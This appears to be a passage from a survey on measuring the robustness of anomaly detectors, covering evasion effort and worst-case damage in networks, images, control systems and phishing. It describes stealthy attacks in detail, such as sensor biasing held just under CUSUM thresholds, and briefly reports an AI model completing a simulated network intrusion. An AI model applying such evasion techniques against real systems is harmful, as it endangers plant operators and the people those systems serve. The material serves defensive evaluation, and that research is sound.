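For three detector-dataset pairs, adding two edges hid every flagged attack. In one of these, VGRNN on CICIDS2017, the detector had flagged only three edges, and three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as 29%. The two LANL results are much stronger evidence, at least for that network, because each is based on more than 350 edges.

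The four pairs that flagged nothing have no effort curve, because the curve starts from attacks that the detector catches. A reader who saw only the success rates might mistake the blanks for robustness, when an attacker needed no disguise. Zhao and Hassan avoid this misreading by printing the number of flagged edges beside each result.

They dropped some attacks because the attacker had no connection to add. For VGRNN on OpTC, this removed 126 candidates and left the 96 in the table. Those candidates should count as failures for the attacker. If the detector would have flagged all 126, then 50 added edges hid 90 of 222 attacks, or 41% rather than 93.8%. The omission hardly matters on LANL because it affected only two to eight edges per detector.

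An intruder can add connections from a computer they already control, and twenty of them would be hard to notice among millions of ordinary events. Choosing which twenty to add is harder, because an attacker without access to the model would first have to build a copy of it. The number of added connections is therefore a sound measure of effort for the last stage of the attack, but it leaves out this earlier work.

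### Numerical limits and working attacks

Most experiments on images and tables limit how far the attacker may change each number. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studies a detector that inspects photographs of manufactured goods. The detector divides each photograph into small patches and uses a neural network to describe them. The anomaly score depends on how far the strangest patches are from their nearest matches in a few photographs of faultless goods.

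The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Finding the best change is awkward because the nearest patch can switch abruptly as the image changes. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network to predict the distances, and used its gradients to improve the image over 20 steps. With four reference photographs, the AUC fell as follows on three collections of images:

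| Images | Unaltered | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | Defence attacked adaptively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5% | 25.8% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

The attacked detector did worse than guessing, which gives an AUC of 50%, because it usually scored faultless goods higher than faulty ones. This was possible because the attack also altered the photographs of faultless goods to make them look faulty. Someone who only wants a faulty part to pass has no reason to do that. The fall in AUC therefore combines the effects of both kinds of alteration, and does not show how many faulty parts would pass at a given threshold or how small a change each would need.

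The defence moves the photograph by a few pixels several times, takes the median of the resulting scores, and passes the patch descriptions through a network trained to undo small alterations. An adaptive attack that accounts for both steps lowered the AUC on MVTec-AD to 67.1% with a limit of 8 on the permitted change. The ordinary attack needed a limit of 16 to reach nearly the same figure (67.0%), so on these images knowing the defence helped the attacker about as much as doubling the permitted change. On VisA the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the ordinary one. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the adaptive search evidently missed better disguises there.

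An attacker who can alter the image file can change a pixel's colour value by 80 as easily as by 8. The limit represents the risk that someone will notice the change, which matters only if a person looks at the picture. An attacker who has to alter the object in front of the camera faces quite different difficulties, which Khan and Krawczyk leave to future work.

Zhao and Hassan built a simple detector, GIDS-Lite, which describes each network connection with 296 numbers and flags connections that PCA with 12 components reconstructs poorly. For each detected attack, they calculated the smallest change to these numbers that would make the detector accept it, where one unit is one standard deviation of a feature in the training data. The median was 1.8 units on CICIDS2017, 1.9 on OpTC, 3.3 on LANL and 12.4 on Campus. Changes of up to 2 units reduced the share of attacks detected on CICIDS2017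 by 78 percentage points.

But many of the 296 numbers come from a random code that identifies each computer. An attacker can switch to a computer with a different code but cannot shift a code by a fraction of a unit. When Zhao and Hassan let the attacker change only the numbers that describe the history between two computers, such as how often they have connected before, the median rose to 7.7 on CICIDS2017 and 4.7 on OpTC. On Campus, no change to those numbers, however large, could disguise 98% of the detected attacks.

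Even these larger distances do not correspond to a number of connections. An attacker who makes ten extra connections both raises the count of earlier contacts and shortens the time since the last one, but the calculation may change either one alone. It also assumes a count can take any value, including a fraction.

Such a calculation is still useful because it gives a lower bound on the distance a real attacker must cover. The bound holds because the search covers every combination of numbers, including all those that a working attack could produce. A large distance means that any real disguise requires a large change in those numbers, but a small distance shows only that a disguise might exist. When an experiment builds the attack from real connections instead, each success proves that a disguise exists, while a failure may only mean that the search was poor.

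### Making normal records look abnormal

Other attackers want to cause false alarms. Some detectors limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The false alarm rate is the share of normal records that the detector flags. If a detector flags 100 real anomalies and 11 of 900 normal records, about 10% of its alarms are false, but its false alarm rate is about 1.2%.

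Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, attacked two methods of this type. Both set aside some normal records, compare each new record's score with theirs, and choose a cut-off that keeps the false discovery rate below a target $\alpha$. The attacker alters $m_a$ of the $m_0$ normal records in a batch of $m$. For a method called AdaDetect, Zhang and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is then at most

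$$\frac{m_0 - m_a}{m}\,\alpha + m_a\, E\!\left[\frac{1}{\max(R,1)}\right],$$

where $R$ is the number of alarms. The first term covers the normal records that the attacker left alone, for which the original guarantee still holds. The second allows for the possibility that every altered record causes a false alarm.

The experiments used 1,000 records, 900 of them normal, and a target false discovery rate of 10%. On simulated data with independent bell-shaped features, the rate was 8% without an attack. It rose to 11% with 10 altered records, 24% with 30, 36% with 50 and 67% with 200. A detector that flagged all 100 anomalies and all 200 altered records would have a rate of 67%, so nearly every alteration must have worked.

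That attacker knew which records were normal. A more realistic attacker queried the detector once on the whole batch, trained a copy on the results, and altered the records closest to being flagged. With 10 altered records, the rate on four real data sets, including card payments and KDD Cup '99, stayed between 7% and 10%. With 200, it rose to between 45% and 70%, depending on the data and the search method. The second method, which can use an isolation forest or a one-class SVM for its scores, did little better, with a rate between 41% and 69% when 200 of 2,000 records were altered.

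None of this hid an attack. In the card data, the share of real frauds that the detector caught rose from 78% to at least 86%. The number of altered records is a reasonable measure of effort for someone who wants to waste investigators' time and has to make a real payment for each record, but it cannot be compared with the number of edits needed to get a fraud accepted.

### Trying the same attack again

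An attacker may not need to change anything if the detector's results vary between runs. An isolation forest uses random samples and splits, so two forests trained on the same data can classify records near the threshold differently. In *Quantifying the Vulnerability of Anomaly Detection Implementations to Nondeterminism-based Attacks*, Ahmed and Neamtiu measured how often one run flags an anomaly that the next run accepts.

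They ran four algorithms from three software toolkits (scikit-learn, R and Matlab) on 55 data sets. Besides isolation forest, one-class SVM and LOF, they tested robust covariance, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the bulk of the data and flags records far from its centre. The table gives the average share of correctly flagged anomalies that a single rerun accepted:

| Algorithm and toolkit | Default settings | Settings chosen for stability |
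|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM, Matlab | 17% | 3.7% |
| Isolation forest, scikit-learn | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Isolation forest, Matlab | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Robust covariance, scikit-learn | 2% | 1.2% |
| Robust covariance, Matlab | 0.1% | 0% |

LOF makes no random choices, so rerunning it never changes its results. The one-class SVM is equally stable in scikit-learn and R but was the least stable of all in Matlab, so stability depends on the implementation as well as the algorithm.

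Repeated attempts help an attacker less than the average acceptance rates suggest, because they work only for borderline records. On the worst data set for scikit-learn's isolation forest, the forest accepted an average of 23.6% of the anomalies per rerun. Over 50 reruns, it accepted 70% of them at least once, whereas it would have accepted practically all of them if each had a 23.6% chance every time.

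Ahmed and Neamtiu say that retrying takes the attacker almost no effort. They cite recommended limits of five queries a second, which would allow 18,000 attempts an hour. But those attempts achieve nothing until the defender retrains the detector, because a trained isolation forest always gives the same record the same score. If the defender retrains once a week, seven reruns take seven weeks. If the defender also fixes the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, retraining on the same data produces the same forest. The attacker also has to resend an attack that the detector has already flagged, and the defender may have blocked the sender by then. The experiments did not measure the main burdens of this method, which are the waiting and the risk of exposure.

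The experiments include one effort measured in dollars. A defender under heavy load might switch to faster settings, and an attacker can create that load by renting flooding attacks for about \$5 to \$20 an hour. Halving the number of trees and using a smaller sample for each made scikit-learn's isolation forest twice as fast, and raised the share of anomalies accepted on a rerun from 4.4% to 5.7%. The attacker would gain little, and only if the defender does retrain with weaker settings in an emergency.

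Changing the toolkit can have a much larger effect. When the defender moved the one-class SVM from scikit-learn to Matlab, the detector accepted 83% of the anomalies it had correctly flagged before. Moving from Matlab to scikit-learn made it flag 47% of the normal records it had previously accepted. The two versions must have been running at very different false alarm rates, which probably explains most of the difference. For LOF, the researchers used the same threshold in each toolkit, and fewer than 1% of verdicts on anomalies changed on average.

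### Which differences between algorithms last

Few of the rankings in these experiments hold across datasets. On LANL, two added edges hid every attack from VGRNN and 94.8% of them from Euler. On OpTC, Euler was easier to evade than VGRNN, with two edges hiding 31.7% of attacks from Euler and 12.5% from VGRNN. Two edges also hid every attack from Argus on LANL, but fifty hid none from it on CICIDS2017. Some of these differences may come from unequal false alarm rates, because each detector used its own threshold.

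The ranking of the image detectors also changed with the dataset. Khan and Krawczyk compared their defended detector with PatchGuard, which trains on altered images. At the same limit of 8, their detector had a higher AUC on MVTec-AD (76.2% against 68.3%) but a lower one on VisA (61.8% against 75.8%). Its lead on MVTec-AD also depends on the attack, since the adaptive attack lowers its AUC to 67.1%. They also report an AUC of 75.1% for a third detector, COBRA, but at a limit of only 2, so it can't be ranked against the other two.

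Changing the cost table can create a difference between classifiers. Logistic regression and the tree-based phishing classifiers had equal medians under both tables. Their shares of resistant sites differed only when the test used eight features and the strict table, with no resistant sites for logistic regression and 17% to 19% for the others. Testing all 30 features would not have shown this difference.

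LOF remains immune to reruns on any data because of how the algorithm works, but this immunity doesn't protect against an attacker who edits the attack. None of these experiments measured how many edits it takes to get the same attacks past LOF, a one-class SVM and an isolation forest at equal false alarm rates, so they can't be used to rank the three by the effort needed to evade them.

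## Measuring the damage an undetected attacker can do

An attacker who has taken over a sensor in a factory or water plant and knows the anomaly detector's threshold can send false readings that stay just below it. Evasion then takes almost no effort, whichever detector is used, but detectors can still differ in how much harm the attacker can do without raising an alarm. Researchers in industrial control therefore often measure that harm instead of effort.

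A detector in a control system usually contains a model of the plant, which predicts the next sensor reading from earlier readings and from the commands sent to pumps and valves. The detector's score depends on how far the actual reading differs from the prediction. Cárdenas and Daescu, in *Evaluating the Security of Anomaly Detection in CPS*, argue that the usual tests of such detectors use random faults or attacks the tester made up, whereas a capable attacker would choose signals that keep the score below the alarm threshold. They propose finding the worst undetected attack and plotting the damage it does against the false alarm rate. For detectors of electricity theft, the damage is the amount of electricity stolen. For a simulated chemical reactor, the danger is excess pressure, and a threshold below 1.8 kept undetected attacks from raising the pressure to 3,000 kilopascals.

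### The trade-off curve

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, developed this idea into a curve. The horizontal axis is the average time between false alarms. The vertical axis is the most an undetected attacker can change an important quantity, such as the acidity of the water, per unit of time. A detector with a lower curve allows less damage for the same rate of false alarms.

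The evaluator finds the horizontal position for a given threshold by running the plant without any attack and dividing the running time by the number of alarms. The vertical position is found by calculating the most damage that false readings can do without raising an alarm at that threshold. The attacker adapts to every threshold, so the share of attacks detected is always zero and cannot be used to compare detectors.

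Urbina and colleagues use the time between false alarms instead of the false alarm rate because some detectors collect evidence over several readings before deciding, so the number of decisions is not fixed. A false alarm rate can also be hard to interpret. A rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes if the detector decides once a second, but about every six weeks if it decides once an hour.

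### Biasing a sensor a little at a time

Suppose the water in a tank stands at 500 mm and rises by 5 mm a second. A controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports 800 mm, and the tank overflows at 1,100 mm. The detector predicts each reading by adding 5 mm to the last one, and raises an alarm if the new reading differs from the prediction by more than 3 mm.

An attacker who controls the sensor makes it report a rise of just over 2 mm a second instead of 5. Every reading is slightly less than 3 mm below the prediction, because each prediction starts from the previous false reading. The tank overflows after about 120 seconds, while the sensor reports a level of only about 740 mm. False readings would not affect a detector that predicted the level from the inflow alone, but small errors in measuring the flow would add up and eventually cause false alarms.

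This detector is stateless, meaning that it judges each reading separately. A stateful detector also takes earlier deviations into account. A common stateful method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total $S$ of the deviations $r$:

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta).$$

The detector raises an alarm when the total $S$ exceeds a threshold. The allowance $\delta$ is slightly larger than the average normal deviation, so $S$ stays near zero when nothing is wrong.

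Let $\delta$ be 1 mm and the threshold 10 mm. The attacker can use up the threshold at once with a reading that is 11 mm too low, but after that can add only 1 mm of error a second. After $n$ seconds, the reported level is at most $10 + n$ mm too low, compared with $3n$ mm for the stateless detector. The sensor reports 800 mm after 78 seconds, and the inlet closes with the water at 890 mm.

CUSUM achieves this with fewer false alarms when normal deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The stateless detector then raises a false alarm about every six minutes, while CUSUM usually goes for hours without one. A stateless threshold has to exceed nearly all normal deviations, but $\delta$ only has to exceed their average, which is 0.8 mm here. However, CUSUM allows a larger error in the first five seconds, which matters if a brief disturbance can cause harm.

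### Results from water plants and a simulated power grid

The three water levels in the example come from a tank in the SWaT testbed, where Urbina and colleagues tried 20 undetected attacks lasting about 40 minutes each. With the stateless detector, the attacker could make the tank overflow unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. CUSUM prevented an overflow while averaging 170 minutes between false alarms. But the researchers ran the plant without attacks for only eight hours, so this average is based on about three false alarms. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 hours.

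In another part of the testbed, the attacker tried to damage the filters by lowering the water's pH below 5. The researchers first tried several simple attacks, all of which were caught by a CUSUM detector with a linear model of the plant. An attack designed to stay below the detection threshold brought the pH below 5 in less than three minutes against a linear model, and in more than five minutes against the most detailed nonlinear one. No model could prevent this indefinitely, so a better model only gave the operators more time.

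The researchers also used recordings from a large American water facility with more than 100 controllers. CUSUM again allowed less deviation than the stateless test. The deviation fell further when each signal was predicted from a closely correlated one as well as from its own past, provided that the attacker controlled only one of the two. These results are calculations of what an attacker could have reported, since nobody attacked the facility.

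In a simulated power grid, the attacker altered the generator commands rather than the sensor readings, and tried to move the grid's frequency away from 60 Hz. CUSUM did better here too, except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every 2.4 seconds on average. With a controller that reacts only to the present error, the attack left a lasting deviation from 60 Hz. A controller that also adds up past errors eventually brought the frequency back, but it let the attacker cause a larger error for a short time.

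Which controller is safer therefore depends on whether damage is measured by the final deviation or the largest one. Urbina and colleagues note that a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can ruin generators, so the final deviation alone would be misleading. The same detector can also get a different damage score with a different controller, so the score describes the whole plant.

Theory also supports accumulating deviations. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) compares CUSUM with the chi-squared detector, a stateless method that squares the deviations and scales them by their normal variation. With two sensors and a false alarm rate between 1% and 10%, the chi-squared threshold is between 4.6 and 9.2, while CUSUM's allowance is about 2. The bias an attacker can maintain scales with the square root of these values, so it is 1.5 to 2.1 times as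 large against the chi-squared detector.

### What counts as undetected

The measured damage depends on which detector the attack has to evade. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) notes that an attack hidden from one type of detector may be visible to another. In the tank example, all the false readings are too low, whereas normal errors fall on both sides of the prediction. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check for such patterns. The attacker then has to mix in errors in the opposite direction, which limits how far they can push the plant.

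CUSUM is also weak against intermittent attacks, because it is designed for changes that persist. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes attackers who stop and start so that its running total can fall between bursts. These attackers benefit when the operator allows very few false alarms, since this requires a high threshold.

Assuming that the attacker never raises an alarm may understate the damage. Operators expect some false alarms, so a few more may not make them suspicious. The attacker in *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) raises alarms at the normal false alarm rate. If that rate is 5%, one reading in 20 can exceed the threshold, and the threshold does not limit how large those readings are.

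At the other extreme, no threshold helps if the attacker controls every sensor and actuator. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker can report exactly what the model predicts while doing anything to the plant.

### The price of assuming less about noise

*Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* compares two thresholds for the chi-squared detector. The usual threshold assumes Gaussian noise. The robust one is $p/A$, where $p$ is the number of sensors and $A$ is the highest acceptable false alarm rate, and it assumes only the noise's mean and covariance.

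With two sensors and a 5% limit on false alarms, the usual threshold is 5.99 and the robust one is 40. The largest undetected bias scales with the square root of the threshold, so an attacker can bias the readings 2.6 times as far against the robust detector. With a 1% limit, the thresholds are 9.21 and 200, and the ratio rises to 4.7. The ratio therefore grows as the operator allows fewer false alarms.

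In a simulation with bell-shaped noise, the usual detector had a false alarm rate of 5% and the robust one 0%. With noise that produced more extreme values, the rates were 29.81% and 0.83%. The 29.81% rate is surprisingly high, because it would be only about 6% if the two sensors' errors jointly followed the distribution named in the paper (Student's t with five degrees of freedom) and had the covariance the detector assumed. The simulated noise probably also varied more than the detector assumed, so the study may overstate the benefit of the robust threshold.

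The researchers measured damage using the reachable set, which contains every state the attacker and the noise can push the plant into without raising an alarm. Calculating this set exactly is slow, so they calculated an ellipsoid that encloses it. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, warn that such ellipsoids can be much larger than the set inside, which exaggerates the damage. Comparing two ellipsoids could therefore rank two detectors wrongly. In this case the researchers also estimated the sets by simulation, and the robust detector's set was larger, as its ellipsoid had been.

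*False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) designs the detector to limit the damage from undetected attacks, rather than only to make attacks easier to detect. It does not assume that the noise's true distribution is known.

### Stealing data without being noticed

Damage can also be measured in computer networks. In *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who smuggles data out of a network inside DNS queries, the requests computers send to look up internet addresses. The attacker gains more by sending more data at once, but doing so is easier to notice.

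The researchers treat this as a game. The defender chooses a detector with a false alarm rate of at most 5%, and the attacker, who knows the detector, chooses the traffic with the highest expected payoff. This expected payoff is the value of the stolen data multiplied by the chance of escaping detection.

If the defender could see the attacker's traffic separately, the best detector would follow a simple rule. To limit the attacker's payoff to $V$, it would flag traffic worth $R$ with probability

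$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{V}{R}\right).$$

With $V = 50$, the detector would flag traffic worth 200 with probability 0.75 and traffic worth 100 with probability 0.5, and would ignore anything worth 50 or less. The defender would then look for the lowest $V$ that keeps false alarms within the limit.

In reality, the attacker's queries are mixed with legitimate ones. Petrova and colleagues therefore trained a neural network by repeatedly finding the attacker's best choice against it and adjusting the network to catch that choice, with a penalty for too many false alarms. They compared the result with four standard detectors on 20,000 real DNS queries:

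| Detector | Attacker's best payoff | Value of the data in that attack | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the attacker | 58.75 | 146.69 | 40% |
| PCA | 85.83 | 167.17 | 51% |
| Isolation forest | 86.74 | 217.94 | 40% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 | 46% |
| Cluster-based LOF | 131.00 | 231.61 | 57% |

The last column is the payoff divided by the value of the data. The attacker's best payoff against PCA, the strongest of the standard detectors, was almost 50% higher than against the specially trained network. The isolation forest and the trained network caught the attacker's best choice equally often, but the best choice against the isolation forest carried about 50% more data, a difference that detection rates alone would not show.

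The researchers estimated each best payoff by trying 30,000 random attacks. When they repeated the estimate 10,000 times, the results ranged only from 58.37 to 58.75, so chance had little effect. A greater concern is that they trained the network with the same payoff formula they used to test it. The formula multiplies the total length of the queries by a measure of how random their text is, so it rewards volume. The network's advantage might not hold against an attacker who only wants to steal one short password.

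### When to measure damage and when to measure effort

Damage is a better measure than effort when evasion takes almost no effort and the harm can range from minor to severe. In the tank example, an attacker who controls the sensor needs only simple arithmetic to stay hidden, and a few extra centimetres of water do less harm than an overflow. Measuring effort would give the stateless detector and CUSUM nearly the same score, even though only one of them prevents the overflow.

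Effort is a better measure than damage when any successful attack is catastrophic. Suppose a company signs its software updates with a secret key, and anyone who copies the key can forge an update. The key is so short that limiting how much data an attacker can steal does not protect it. The worst undetected damage is therefore the same for every detector the attacker can evade, and only the effort needed to evade them distinguishes them. Effort also lets us compare detectors when nobody can agree on a price for the harm, as with leaked medical records.

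A damage measure can leave out much of the attacker's work. Urbina and colleagues had to connect a device to the testbed's internal network before they could alter any readings, and they assumed that the attacker knew the plant model, the test and the threshold. Their curve does not measure the effort needed to get that access or knowledge.

The output-to-output gain measures the largest loss of performance an attacker can cause while keeping the detector's signal small. *Fundamental limitations of sensitivity metrics for anomaly impact analysis in LTI systems* (2025) explains that this gain suits deliberate attacks better than older measures because it considers damage and detectability together. But Anand and colleagues report that the gain is infinite for some plants, in which a growing disturbance can cancel itself out in the readings. Two plants with infinite gains cannot be ranked against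 each other. One remedy is to limit the total energy of the attack signal, which makes the gain finite for any stable system.

### Damage at each level of effort

Damage and effort can be combined by calculating the most harm an undetected attacker can do with each budget. If $H(x')$ is the harm done by an altered attack $x'$, the most damage possible with budget $b$ is

$$D(b) = \max \{\, H(x') : x' \in A(x),\ C(x,x') \le b,\ s(x') \le \theta \,\}.$$

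With no limit on $b$, $D(b)$ is the pure damage measure. If every successful attack counts as equally harmful, the minimal evasion cost is the lowest budget at which $D(b)$ rises above zero.

Suppose an attacker who controls one sensor can do \$10,000 of undetected damage against detector P and \$40,000 against detector Q. An attacker who controls three sensors can do \$500,000 against P and \$60,000 against Q. Q is better if we compare only the largest possible damage, but P is better against an attacker who can take over just one sensor. How much each case matters depends on the attackers the defender expects.

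In control systems, the number of compromised devices is a common measure of effort. An attacker may need several because a false reading has to agree with the others. Anand and colleagues give the example of a motor whose speed and torque are linked, so falsifying only the speed is easy to notice. In a standard model of a power network with five generators, a perfectly hidden attack on one generator requires control of two additional devices, while the same attack on another requires six. The review treats the first attack as more likely, which is reasonable unless the six devices share a weakness. It then combines likelihood with damage to estimate risk.

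*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) measures harm at several budgets on data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors. A separate model uses the data to judge the condition of parts such as the pump and the cooler. The attacker changes the scale and offset of some sensors' readings to make a worn part look healthier, and the budget limits the total size of these changes.

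The detector flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single sensor, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. But in 64.7% of the combinations of sensors and parts that the researchers examined, a small coordinated change could alter the assessment of the part with almost no effect on the detector. Attacks designed to exploit this made a part look healthier than it was in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases, compared with 5.1% to 7.3% for attacks designed only to avoid detection. Some attacks raised alarms, but among those that didn't, the attacks designed to exploit the weakness still did better on four of five splits of the data, mostly at small budgets.

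At larger budgets both kinds raised more alarms, partly because the researchers scaled each attack to use its whole budget. A real attacker could use less, so $D(b)$ never falls as the budget grows. The budget also doesn't count the effort of taking over the sensors, which may well be the hardest part.

Chebolu and colleagues also calculated the smallest change in the detector's output per unit of harm, and used it to rank groups of sensors for checking. Ten checks in this order found a median of four successful undetected attacks, compared with none in random order. Ranking the groups by how strongly their sensors affect the verdict, without considering the detector, also led to four. Across all attacks and operating conditions, the measure had almost no correlation with the actual harm (−0.075), so the researchers recommend it for choosing what to check but not for predicting damage.

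## What exercises and incident records show about real attackers

Minimal evasion cost and worst-case damage both omit the hours an attacker spends learning about a system and trying things that fail. Researchers can measure those hours by asking people to attack a system and timing them. Evidence about uninvited attackers has to come from security companies' records and published incident reports.

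### Timing a break-in

Time without a breach is by itself a poor measure of security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years and still be easy to break into. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed adapting engineers' measures of reliability by replacing time with the attacker's effort. Mean time to failure becomes mean effort to breach, and the chance that a machine is still running after a given time becomes the chance that a system is still secure after an attacker has spent a given effort. A plot of that chance against effort is much like an effort curve, but it also reflects differences in attackers' skill and luck.

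In *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) studied students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden who had permission to break into a computer network and recorded the time they spent. The researchers divided the attackers' work into three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare because the attackers know too little. In the standard attack phase, they apply known methods and breaches become much more frequent. In the innovative phase, they have run out of known methods and have to invent new ones, so breaches are rare again.

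During the standard phase, the times between breaches roughly followed an exponential distribution. If the mean is $m$ hours, the chance of working for $e$ hours without a breach is

$$P(E > e) = e^{-e/m},$$

where the $e$ on the right that carries the exponent is the usual constant, about 2.718. With a mean of five hours, half of all breaches come within 3.5 hours, but 14% take more than ten. The distribution also has no memory. A pair of students who have worked for ten hours without success can expect to need another five, exactly like a pair who have just started. That is plausible for people working through a list of known methods, any of which might succeed.

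A single mean can hide large differences in skill. Suppose half the attackers need one hour on average and the other half need nine. The overall mean is five hours, but 37% of attackers break in during the first hour, compared with 18% if every attacker needed five hours on average. After ten hours, almost everyone still trying belongs to the slower half. A defender who expects skilled attackers should look at the early part of the curve.

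Learning also affects the average. If an attacker spends ten hours learning about a system and then five hours on each breach, the first breach takes 15 hours, but ten breaches take 60 hours, an average of six each. Motivation is harder to allow for. Students with permission to attack have no reason to fear arrest, whereas a criminal may spend extra hours avoiding notice. A criminal who expects a large payoff may also persist long after a student would have given up. Jonsson and Olovsson timed break-ins, so their results do not show how long it takes to get past an anomaly detector.

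### When software replaces working hours

Estimates of attacker effort in hours of human work also go out of date as tools improve. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an AI model had completed a simulated attack on a company network in some of its attempts. The institute had estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. An attacker with access to such a model must still spend time setting it up and money running it, but may no longer need 20 hours of expert work.

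The result measures the model's ability to attack a network, not its ability to evade an anomaly detector. The simulation had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms. An attack that has to stay unnoticed could take much longer or fail.

Automation can also change which detector is more robust. Suppose one detector takes 20 hours of routine trial and error to evade, and another takes 10 hours of work that software can't do. The first is more robust as long as people do all the work themselves. If software cuts the routine work to one hour, the second becomes more robust. A measurement of effort in working hours therefore needs a date and a description of the attackers' tools.

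### A contest that counted probes

Attackers can rank differently by the number of probes they use than by the time they take. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 contest in which entrants had to evade a black-box phishing detector with as few probes as possible. The winning team used 320 probes but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first to submit.

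The order of submission is only a rough guide to hours worked, since a team may have started late or worked on and off. The rules also rewarded teams for using fewer probes, however long that took. Still, the result is a real example of what the earlier comparison of probes and computing time showed with invented numbers, that the attack with the fewest probes need not be the quickest. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing, so counting probes left out most of what went into their attacks.

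Published research rarely measures the human work behind an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in money, which covered only expenses, and none measured the attackers' working time.

### What phishers did to a commercial detector

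At a research seminar in 2022, people from industry remarked that real attackers guess rather than use the gradient-based searches described earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident in which anyone had used gradients or the kind of optimised disguise that researchers study.

They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing samples, which the company's experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small part of the rest, and the project's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The phishers used techniques known for decades, much like the image tricks that NIST mentions.

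The many unfamiliar pages show that an attacker can get past a classifier without trying to. A classifier trained on examples of phishing and legitimate sites may give no clear result for a page that resembles neither. An anomaly detector trained on legitimate pages would be more likely to flag it, but it would also flag unusual legitimate pages. We therefore can't infer from the company's results how an anomaly detector would have done on the same samples.

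The sample also favours some attacks over others, because it contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about and excludes any it confidently accepted. An attacker who makes the smallest change that works ends up near the detector's decision boundary and might appear in the sample, but one who goes further to be safe would not. Chance matters too, because even if none of 100 randomly chosen pages had come from an optimised search, the true share could be as high as 3.6%.

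In a talk announced in Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023), two members of the team presented 11 tactics that phishers were using. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) found that low-effort, realistic changes to phishing sites reduced several detectors' performance by 3–10%. Some detectors showed no statistically significant drop under the most realistic attacks, although a small drop can be hard to distinguish from chance.

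The easiest phishing attack may be close to the usual one. Allagan and colleagues found that a single surface edit was often enough to disguise a site, and the phishers in the company's data also made simple changes to the page's appearance. The two studies used different detectors and counted different changes, so they do not show that phishers find the easiest attack. But they make it less likely that phishers generally need far more sophisticated methods than the ones they use.

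### Getting past several layers

Attackers usually face more than one detector. Facebook's spam detection, another case that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop bulk attacks, including those that send many probes. Only a few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful.

Facebook's response to spam is delayed and depends on several layers, all of which a spammer must get past. The theorems about probes assume that the attacker gets a verdict on each record and can tell which detector gave it. But a spammer whose message disappears cannot easily tell which layer stopped it, and an account that sends hundreds of slightly different messages may not last long enough to find one that gets through. Evading the whole system can therefore take much more effort than evading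 the last layer alone.

### Eight documented attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed attacks that others had described as real or practical. Most came from a catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and the rest from well-known research. For each attack, they asked whether anyone had carried it out with malicious intent, whether it would achieve what a real attacker wants, and whether an easier method would do the same.

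| Target | What happened | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus software | It accepted malicious files | Outsiders who disclosed the weakness |
| Proofpoint spam filter | A copied model helped to evade one part of the filter | Outsiders who disclosed the weakness |
| Face recognition service | Anyone could obtain its code and training data | The service had misconfigured a server |
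| Translation service | Researchers copied it for one pair of languages | Academics |
| Face recognition software | A printed patch on a hat prevented recognition | Academics |
| Speaker verification | It accepted the wrong person's voice | Academics |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed a face check and obtained \$77 million | Criminals |
| Google search | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying results | Microsoft denied it |

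Only the tax fraud was clearly a malicious attack that caused serious harm. The fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos made with machine learning, to pass as other people. So these criminals did use machine learning, but nothing in the review's account suggests that they tailored the images to the weaknesses of that particular face recognition system.

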